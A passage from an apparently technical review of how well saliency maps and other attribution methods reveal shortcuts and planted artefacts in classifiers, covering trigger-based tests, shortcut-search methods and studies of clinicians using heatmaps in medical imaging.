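When the network relied on the tag and the image contained it, the maps marked it fairly well. Results for the stripes were similar. But the maps also marked the tag when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the Gradient maps of normal networks were closer to the ideal tag-only map (0.76) than those of networks that relied on the tag (0.71). In 11 of the 12 combinations of task and method, the two networks' maps were also more alike on images with the tag than on images without it, even though only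 one of the networks relied on the tag. The 2026 experiment with a translucent logo on cats and dogs found much the same problem.

The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps don't reveal an unknown artefact, but by their own scale, values of 0.24 to 0.39 mean that the two networks' maps were quite different. Some of that difference is probably noise, since SSIM is close to zero for any two noisy maps. Comparing two normal networks would have shown how much of it was. The conclusion is still plausible for a simpler reason. The developer has no normal network to compare with, and couldn't tell from a slightly odd map of an untagged hand that the cause is a tag.

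For the blur, the known-signal values were low on all three tasks, between 0.13 and 0.35. Zhou and colleagues also had poor results for artefacts without a distinct shape. However, another table in the paper's appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, without explaining the difference. The ideal map is also questionable, because it marks the entire background. A network could detect blur from a few edges, and a faithful map would then leave most of the background dark.

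### Whether people rejected the faulty classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers with the help of explanations. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other.

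Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and some saw only the classifier's predictions. Others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, or the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user chooses, such as floppy ears. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Spurious classifier, not told | Spurious classifier, told |
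|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who used TCAV clearly rejected the spurious classifiers, and only when they were given the warning. The warning did not change the median ratings of those who used SmoothGrad, even though a tag should be easy to find on a map once someone is looking for it.

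The maps had some effect. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious classifiers a 3, while people who saw only predictions gave them a 4. The SmoothGrad group also rated the normal classifiers one point higher than the spurious ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and that rating would not stop a faulty classifier from going into use.

TCAV's success doesn't help much with unknown artefacts, because somebody has to put the artefact on the list of concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues compared only TCAV's scores for parts of the hand, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal networks. Their advice on saliency maps also covers only visible artefacts that a developer already suspects. The developer can confirm such an artefact by computing maps for the class it indicates on images that contain it.

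### Implanted triggers

Security researchers plant features to study trojan attacks. In a trojan attack, someone trains a network to behave normally unless the image contains a trigger, such as a small patch, that makes it predict a class the attacker chose. The trigger is therefore a known cause of the prediction. In 2023, Casper and colleagues used such triggers to test 16 attribution methods from Captum, a standard software library. They measured the average absolute difference between each attribution map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

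Most methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but only occlusion consistently beat a blank map, which gives every pixel a score of zero. Occlusion, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published in 2013, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the prediction changes.

The blank map is harder to beat than it seems. Let $T$ be the set of pixels in the trigger and $a_i$ the score of pixel $i$, which is at most 1. The blank map's total error is $|T|$, so another map beats it if

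$$\sum_{i\in T}(1-a_i) + \sum_{i\notin T}|a_i| < |T| \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_{i\in T}a_i > \sum_{i\notin T}|a_i|$$

If all the scores are positive, a map needs an Attr% above 50% to beat the blank map. For a trigger that covers 1% of the image, the map must be more than 99 times brighter on the trigger than elsewhere, so it can show the trigger clearly and still do worse than the blank map. Yet a map that marked a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else would do better than the blank map. The result is therefore good evidence for occlusion but only weak evidence against the other 15 methods.

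Occlusion is well suited to finding a compact trigger because covering the trigger removes the whole cause of the prediction. But like every attribution method, it needs an image that contains the trigger, so a developer who has no such images can't find the trigger this way. If the developer does have them, the strange predictions might be noticeable without drawing any maps.

### Rehearsing on a model with a known artefact

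Zhou and colleagues advise trying the planned method first on a similar model that has to use a planted artefact. For this trial, the developer should use the same kind of model and the same settings as in the real analysis.

A failure is a good reason to distrust the method, but a pass shows much less. The networks in the study by Adebayo and colleagues had the same design and the same X-rays, yet maps that marked a tag reasonably well apparently failed on a blur. In text, the same method can find every planted word and still miss half of a two-word shortcut. A developer could rehearse with several artefacts, but the assurance grows slowly. Suppose a method misses a share $p$ of all kinds of artefact, and it passes with $m$ kinds drawn at random. The values of $p$ that remain compatible with this, at the usual 95% level, are those for which

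$$(1-p)^m \ge 0.05$$

After five passes, $p$ could still be as high as 45%. In practice the situation is worse, because the artefacts a developer thinks of are likely to be ones that people can see and describe, not a random sample.

Because of the false alarms, the developer should add a second model to the rehearsal, trained on data in which the artefact is equally common in every class, and check that its maps look different from the first model's. The study with 200 participants is a reason to let a colleague choose and plant the artefact, so that the developer has to find it without knowing what it is, as with the real model.

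### Four ways to search for candidates

Several recent methods automate part of the search by proposing candidate features, testing them on the model or combining evidence from a whole dataset. For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model suggest patterns and then edit them out. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, which compares the saliency maps of three networks. Bacha and George's method, training feature attribution, maps the training images instead of the test image. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) hides one named concept at a time and records how the output changes.

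| Method | What the developer has to name | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| UNMASK | Nothing | Training texts with labels, the model's probabilities, two language models |
| OSCAR | An attribute, such as sex, recorded for each image | Two additional networks, roughly aligned images |
| Training feature attribution | Nothing | The training images, the network's gradients |
| Hide and Seek | A list of concepts | A collection of images, a vision-language model, the model's outputs |

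### Editing patterns out of texts

UNMASK first gives GPT-4o 5,000 training texts in small batches, without their labels. GPT-4o proposes superficial patterns, such as whether the second sentence contains "never" or "not", and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK then removes faulty and duplicate patterns, tests which of the rest are associated with a label, and repeats the test on separate data. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, these steps reduced 625 proposals to 10.

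An association in the data doesn't show that the model uses the pattern. GPT-4o therefore rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a different language model checks the result. With $x'$ for the rewritten text and $y$ for the label associated with the pattern, the effect is

$$\Delta p = p(y\mid x') - p(y\mid x)$$

Earlier work had already found that models for this task rely on negation and on words shared between the two sentences, so Ravuru and Srivastava did not need to plant artefacts. UNMASK found both without either being specified in advance. It confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model. For BERT, removing the confirmed patterns lowered the probability by 7 to 15 percentage points on average.

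The pattern that failed on both models had the strongest association with a label in the data. The paper presents it as proof that a model need not rely on a pattern strongly associated with a label. But the average change was 7.4 points, as large as for some patterns that passed, and the test had only 27 pairs of texts. The paper estimates that a test of that size would detect such an effect about a third of the time. So the model may well use this pattern too.

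A check on film reviews was more convincing. Words like "terrible" were strongly associated with the label, but when GPT-4o replaced them while keeping the sentiment, the predictions hardly changed. Of the 13 patterns UNMASK could test, it reported none as shortcuts. A saliency map that highlighted "terrible" could still be correct, because the prediction may depend on the word's meaning, and UNMASK tests only whether it depends on the particular wording.

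On a dataset of toxic comments, UNMASK returned ten patterns, six of which contained words for religious, racial or other groups. Together they covered six of the eight groups that people had labelled in the data, though not men or women. The ten single words most associated with toxicity were all insults and covered none of the groups. However, the pattern with the largest effect consisted of derogatory words such as "idiot", which are surely part of what makes a comment toxic, so someone still has to decide which of the reported patterns are artefacts. When patterns occur together in a text, UNMASK edits them out at the same time, so the measured effect may be too large for any one of them. A shortcut based on topic or style can't be written as a line of code, so UNMASK would miss it.

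### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

OSCAR is for cases where the developer suspects an attribute, for example the patient's sex, but doesn't know how it shows in the image. It compares the network under test with one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the attribute itself. For each network, the program divides every saliency map into regions, ranks the regions by attribution, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then removes from the first and third rankings whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict, and correlates the remainders:

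$$\rho = \mathrm{Corr}\big(e_{\text{test}},\, e_{\text{attribute}}\big)$$

A high value means that the network under test has moved its attribution towards the regions that reveal the attribute.

Achara and colleagues created shortcuts by choosing unbalanced training data, without adding anything to the images. One network learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs, including only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. With Grad-CAM maps, the correlation was 0.96, but it became negative when they raised the share of such exceptions to 40%. For chest X-rays in which sex was linked to fluid around the lungs, the correlation fell from 0.91 towards zero. A more common check, which tests whether the attribute can be read from the network's internal values, hardly distinguished the biased face network from the balanced one.

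The significance test is too lenient, though, because it shuffles the regions as if they were independent. Grad-CAM stretches a very coarse grid over the image, which alone gives neighbouring regions similar ranks. An experiment provides better evidence. The researchers reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR had linked to sex and strengthened the task-related ones. On the faces, this raised one network's accuracy for the worst-affected group from 20.8% to 74.8%, while moving the same adjustments to other parts of the image left it at 21.1% on average. On chest X-rays, the same method raised it only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and for a second network it fell slightly. The researchers also used labelled images from each group to choose the strength of the adjustments.

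In the X-ray example with the timestamp, a developer could use the hospital as the attribute, and OSCAR might then point to the top-left corner. OSCAR would not help if the records didn't say where the images came from.

### Tracing a prediction to training images

A map of a test image can't show an artefact that occurs only in the training images. Training feature attribution deals with this by first finding the training images that pull the network's parameters in the same direction as the test image, or in the opposite one. With $\ell$ for the loss and $\theta$ for the parameters, it calculates

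$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(x_{\text{train}}),\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_{\text{test}})\big), \qquad M = \nabla_{x_{\text{train}}} S$$

$S$ measures how strongly the training image supports or opposes the correct answer for the test image. $M$ is a saliency map that shows which pixels in the training image are responsible for that effect.

Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of every training image of a sheep, but not to the images of cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. The new method retrieved training images of sheep with the square and highlighted the square. Grad-CAM was at a disadvantage because the test image had no square to highlight. But a developer who didn't know about the square would be in the same position, so the comparison is realistic.

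In a larger test with dogs, ships and cars, the researchers varied the share of dogs that had a coloured patch. As the share grew, the network classified more ships with the patch as dogs, and a larger part of the strongest attribution fell on the patch in the training images. Some of this increase in attribution may reflect how many of the selected training images had a patch. The test also used ships to which the researchers had added the patch, which requires knowing about the patch in advance. It included no network for which the patch was common but useless, so false alarms like those on the hospital tag remain possible.

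### Hiding named concepts

Hide and Seek needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models that a developer can use but not inspect. For each concept, such as "smiling", a vision-language model finds the 50 best-matching images in a collection and locates the concept in each one. The program hides that region, giving $\tilde x$, and averages the change in the output $M$ over the $K$ images:

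$$\mathrm{Attr}(c) = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[M(x_i) - M(\tilde x_i)\big]$$

It then divides the average by the standard deviation of the individual changes, so that concepts with erratic effects score lower.

Tokas and colleagues compared Hide and Seek's scores with the effect of blacking out regions that people or a segmentation program had outlined. On photographs of faces, the rank correlation was between 0.42 and 0.62 for three networks, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV. On everyday scenes it was only 0.26 to 0.34. The researchers acknowledge that this test favours Hide and Seek, because both hide regions and measure the change. As a deletion test, it can also miss a concept when something else in the image is enough for the same prediction.

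The researchers then applied the method to ten image-captioning models, using 79 kinds of object as concepts. A tie was among the 20 objects that pushed captions most strongly towards words for men in nine of the models, and a cake was among the top 20 for women in seven. Nobody had to label the people or objects in the photographs or guess beforehand that cakes mattered, but "cake" had to be on the list of concepts. The method would find a hospital tag only if someone had thought to include it. Lighting can't be on the list, because it isn't confined to a region that can be hidden.

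## What studies of medical imaging show about attributions in use

Developers of medical classifiers often display a saliency map beside each prediction, assuming that a doctor will notice when the network relies on the wrong part of the image. Researchers have studied this use of attributions more closely than any other, partly because it is easy to study. Radiologists outline tumours and other lesions, so researchers can compare the maps with the outlines. Several hospitals have released their images, and researchers can count how often doctors diagnose the same cases correctly with and without a map. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed such explanations, 23 of them from 2025.

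An outline shows where the disease is but not what the network uses, so a map that correctly marks a timestamp the network relies on gets no credit. Most medical datasets contain no planted feature like the hospital tag that Adebayo and colleagues added to hand X-rays, so agreement with an outline measures how plausible a map looks.

### Brain tumours and the rest of the slice

One popular dataset contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of brain tumour, which radiologists have outlined. In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) classified the tumours with high accuracy using no information about the tumours themselves. They suspect that the radiologists' choice of slices revealed the tumour type. A pituitary tumour, for example, lies at the base of the brain, so a slice through it shows anatomy that many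 other slices don't.

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) used this dataset to examine contrastive Grad-CAM consistency (CGC). This training technique rewards a network when flipping or cropping an image flips or crops its Grad-CAM map in the same way. The network never receives the tumour outlines.

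| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Maps whose brightest point is in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of attribution in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Score for removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but they became more faithful by only some of the three faithfulness scores. The rest of the slice also reveals the tumour type, so a map that marks healthy tissue may be correct.

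The scores for separate tumour types show how little can be concluded from either kind of measure here. With ordinary training, the network classified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the brightest point of the map was in the tumour only 7% of the time. The same maps had an excellent deletion score of 0.07, while those for meningiomas, another of the three types, scored 0.69. On insertion, the meningioma maps did better, scoring 0.96 against 0.43 for pituitary tumours. Both results would follow if the network tends to classify any badly damaged image as a meningioma, in which case the scores reflect that tendency more than the quality of the maps.

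### Cancers in dense breasts

Dense breast tissue can hide cancers on a mammogram because it looks white, as many cancers do. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tested whether saliency maps are also worse for women with dense breasts. The audit covered three convolutional networks and three mapping methods (Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion), using 1,345 mammogram views that contained cancer.

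A map scored a hit if its brightest point lay within 5 mm of the cancer. Jaheen also measured how much brighter the map was on the cancer than on the rest of the breast. With $s$ for the cancer's share of the attribution, $M$ for its area and $B$ for the area of the breast, the score is essentially

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{s/M}{(1-s)/(B-M)}$$

A uniform map scores 0 however large the cancer is, and each additional point means the cancer is twice as bright relative to its surroundings. This correction for size matters because, as Jaheen notes, a fixed map of where lesions usually occur can outscore the maps of trained classifiers.

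Grad-CAM hit 44% of the cancers in dense breasts and 58% of those in other breasts. But calcifications, clusters of tiny specks that all the methods marked poorly, made up 58.7% of the cancers in dense breasts and 31.8% of those in other breasts. The table shows the difference between dense and other breasts before and after Jaheen adjusted for lesion type, size and similar factors.

| Method | Hits per 100 cancers, before | Hits per 100 cancers, after | Brightness score, before | Brightness score, after |
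|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Among the adjusted differences, only the one for occlusion's brightness score remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of that difference came from one of the three networks, and it shrank to −0.24 and lost significance when Jaheen adjusted each method separately.

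Some of the unadjusted difference may come from the classifiers rather than from errors in the maps. Jaheen filled in each cancer with surrounding tissue and measured how much more the classifier's cancer score fell than when other regions of the same shape were filled in. The extra fall was smaller in dense breasts, even after adjustment, so the classifiers apparently relied less on the cancers there. A faithful map should then mark those cancers less strongly. The filling could exaggerate this effect, since the classifier may still score a patch of dense white tissue as a lesion. The data also leave out cancers that dense tissue hid completely, because they include only lesions that a radiologist had found.

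### Deletion tests on breast MRI

To measure faithfulness on real scans, researchers usually delete the highlighted patches. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, did this for a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. They replaced patches with black, with white or with the lowest value in the image, or used attention masking, which removes a patch from the calculation by preventing the rest of the network from attending to it.

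The scores below are the network's average confidence as patches are removed, starting with the most important, so a lower score is better. Gradient attention rollout adds gradients to attention rollout, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
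| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches are replaced with black, most methods look about as good as random removal, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse. The black value was far outside the range of real scans, so a few black patches probably ruined the prediction wherever they were. With attention masking, all the methods clearly beat random removal. Poolpol and colleagues prefer this test, partly because it separates the methods better, but a test that does so can still rank them wrongly.

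Comparisons between Grad-CAM and attention have another problem. A Grad-CAM map explains one class, such as "malignant", whereas attention weights are the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. The attention weights of the last layer scored 0.407. Grad-CAM's apparent advantage may therefore come from being specific to one class. Averaging the maps is only a rough way to remove that difference. The network was also right on just 57% of the 116 test scans, so the ranking may not hold for a better classifier.

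### Warning of errors at another hospital

An unfaithful saliency map could still help a doctor if it looked odd whenever the prediction was wrong, particularly at a new hospital, where classifiers often do worse. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States. They tested both on further NIH images, images from Stanford, and images from two hospitals in Hanoi that they treated as one site. This gave 303,768 decisions per network, one for each finding on each X-ray.

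Saporta and colleagues reported in 2022 that saliency maps locate chest findings less accurately than radiologists do. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, hit the outline 88.8% of the time. The convolutional network's hit rate varied widely. It was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at NIH and 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining, a much smaller target, in Hanoi.

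Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a map could warn of an error by measuring how strongly it concentrated on the chest. They divided the chest's share of the attribution by its share of the image, much as *Feature salience* did for its logo. They compared this ratio with the network's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the threshold for reporting a finding. Between 47% and 66% of the reported findings were wrong, depending on the network and site. The first three columns of numbers below show the probability that a correct report gets a higher value than a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. The last two show how much that probability changes when the map is added to a detector that already uses confidence and agreement between the X-ray and its mirror image.

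| Site | Confidence, convolutional | Map, convolutional | Map, transformer | Change from adding map, convolutional | Change from adding map, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.524 | +0.002 | +0.000 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.536 | −0.009 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.522 | −0.023 | +0.002 |

The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. Adding the map made the convolutional network's detector worse in Hanoi. At NIH, reports with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong once confidence was taken into account, so the detector had learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi it was a sign that the report was right. The link between concentration and error changed in the same direction for LIME and SHAP maps. Much of the reversal seems to come from differences in which findings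 the network reported at each site, because for individual findings the maps were close to useless at both.

The design of the convolutional network helps to explain the result. In this network, Grad-CAM is just the positive part of the class activation map $M_c$, and that map adds up to the score itself:

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit, $b_c$ is a constant, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map. The map shows where the score came from, but it is not independent evidence that the score is right. A false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the map marks the chest whether or not disease is present.

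That also shows a weakness of the test. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's reports had maps less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map would be, so the measure could do little more than detect when the network relied on areas outside the body. A radiologist might notice that a map marks the wrong part of a lung, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test readers. They acknowledge that other summaries of a map might work better. Recalibrating the detector with labelled cases from the new hospital improved the detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052, but did not improve the detection of false alarms.

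A map may be more informative when it is compared with the lesion itself. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that four algorithms for diagnosing polyps in the bowel were more accurate when the heatmap covered more of the polyp. This may be because large, clearly visible polyps are easier both to cover and to diagnose. A doctor would need to know whether heatmap coverage is a better sign of a correct diagnosis than the algorithm's own confidence.

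### Effects on clinicians' decisions

Even a map that correctly exposes a shortcut helps only if the reader acts on it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized study of 457 hospital clinicians diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure, published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers deliberately biased one model by training it to predict age, then presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Its maps highlighted the collarbones and vertebrae, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

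Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Ordinary models raised it by 2.9 percentage points without maps and 4.4 with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without maps and 9.1 with them. The maps may have slightly reduced the harm from biased models, but the difference of about 2 points was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

The review by Ud Din and colleagues suggests that this gap between liking maps and benefiting from them is common. Of 33 studies that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six deliberately tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions, and two of those found that they did. In another experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect advice. The review leaves that experiment out of its main count because researchers had drawn the heatmaps by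 hand, but this is almost an advantage for studying how radiologists use them, since poor maps can't be the reason for the result.

The review also reports better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies, but this overstates how much the maps help. One of the 23 had 35 neurosurgeons assess brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the maps, but the second increase was not significant. Of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of the maps, 31% went from right to wrong. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during real work and did not change any of their diagnoses.

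Later studies have found both too much trust and too little:

- Half of the 33 physicians surveyed by Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, trusted false AI diagnoses, although 88% said that it was important for AI to explain itself.
- Seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) complained that the maps for a muscle disease were "very broad and generic". Five distrusted the model completely and the other two leaned that way.
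- In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), eight readers had first called a malignant lesion benign. The AI correctly called it malignant, but seven of them thought that its heatmap marked the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis.

The ultrasound case is a single example that the researchers chose, and the readers might have rejected the prediction without a map. Still, it shows the problem with assuming that a map should mark only a lesion.

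The strongest recent result in favour of explanations comes from Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas, first with AI predictions and later with explanations too. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four of the dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations named features that dermatologists recognise and showed where they were. The system had learned to produce them from dermatologists' annotations, which is quite different from computing a saliency map for a network that has already been trained. The dermatologists also saw the same images in both phases, so some of the gain may come from seeing them a second time.

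### Faster reading and gross faults

Saliency maps could be useful even if they did not improve diagnostic accuracy, for example by saving time. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they may have read faster because they had already seen the images, and the study did not compare the maps with a prediction alone. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), an experiment on photographs of sore throats, found that explanations helped. However, it used only correct advice, so explanations that merely made people more willing to agree would have produced the same result.

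There is better evidence that maps can help developers catch gross faults. *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer's disease MRI dataset* (2025) describes networks that distinguish patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The researchers trained identical networks on full scans, on scans from which software had removed the skull, and on versions of both reduced to black and white. Comparing performance and heatmaps across these versions suggested that the networks relied on the outline of the brain left by the skull removal rather than on changes in brain tissue. As with the copyright tag on the horse photographs, researchers used the maps to locate a possible fault and altered images to test for it.

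A developer has time for such tests and can look at hundreds of maps. A developer who saw bones highlighted in patient after patient would probably have worried about Jabbour and colleagues' biased model. A doctor who sees a single patient's map alongside a confident prediction is in a much weaker position to notice such a pattern.

### Other fields

Ud Din and colleagues limit their conclusions to images, excluding patient records, time series and text. The hit rates are specific to the diseases and networks tested, so they can't be assumed to hold for other images, such as photographs of birds. But the link between a class activation map and the score holds for any network that averages its last feature maps and applies a linear layer, whatever the image shows.

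The relation between maps and errors can also change when a system is used at a different site. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (2023) found a similar reversal in a system that rates surgeons' skill from video. At one hospital, the system's explanations were more reliable for operations on one size of prostate than on another (0.54 against 0.47). At a second hospital there was no difference, and at a third the order was reversed (0.58 against 0.63).

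The effects on readers are harder to generalize to other fields. Radiologists know that a collarbone is not a sign of pneumonia, but a bank employee may not know which features should predict a default, so a misleading explanation could be harder for the employee to spot. However, people who use a system every day for the same narrow task may learn how it tends to behave. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time to test this.

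Written explanations can also mislead experts, depending on their form. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists received advice from a language model. They did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors use themselves.
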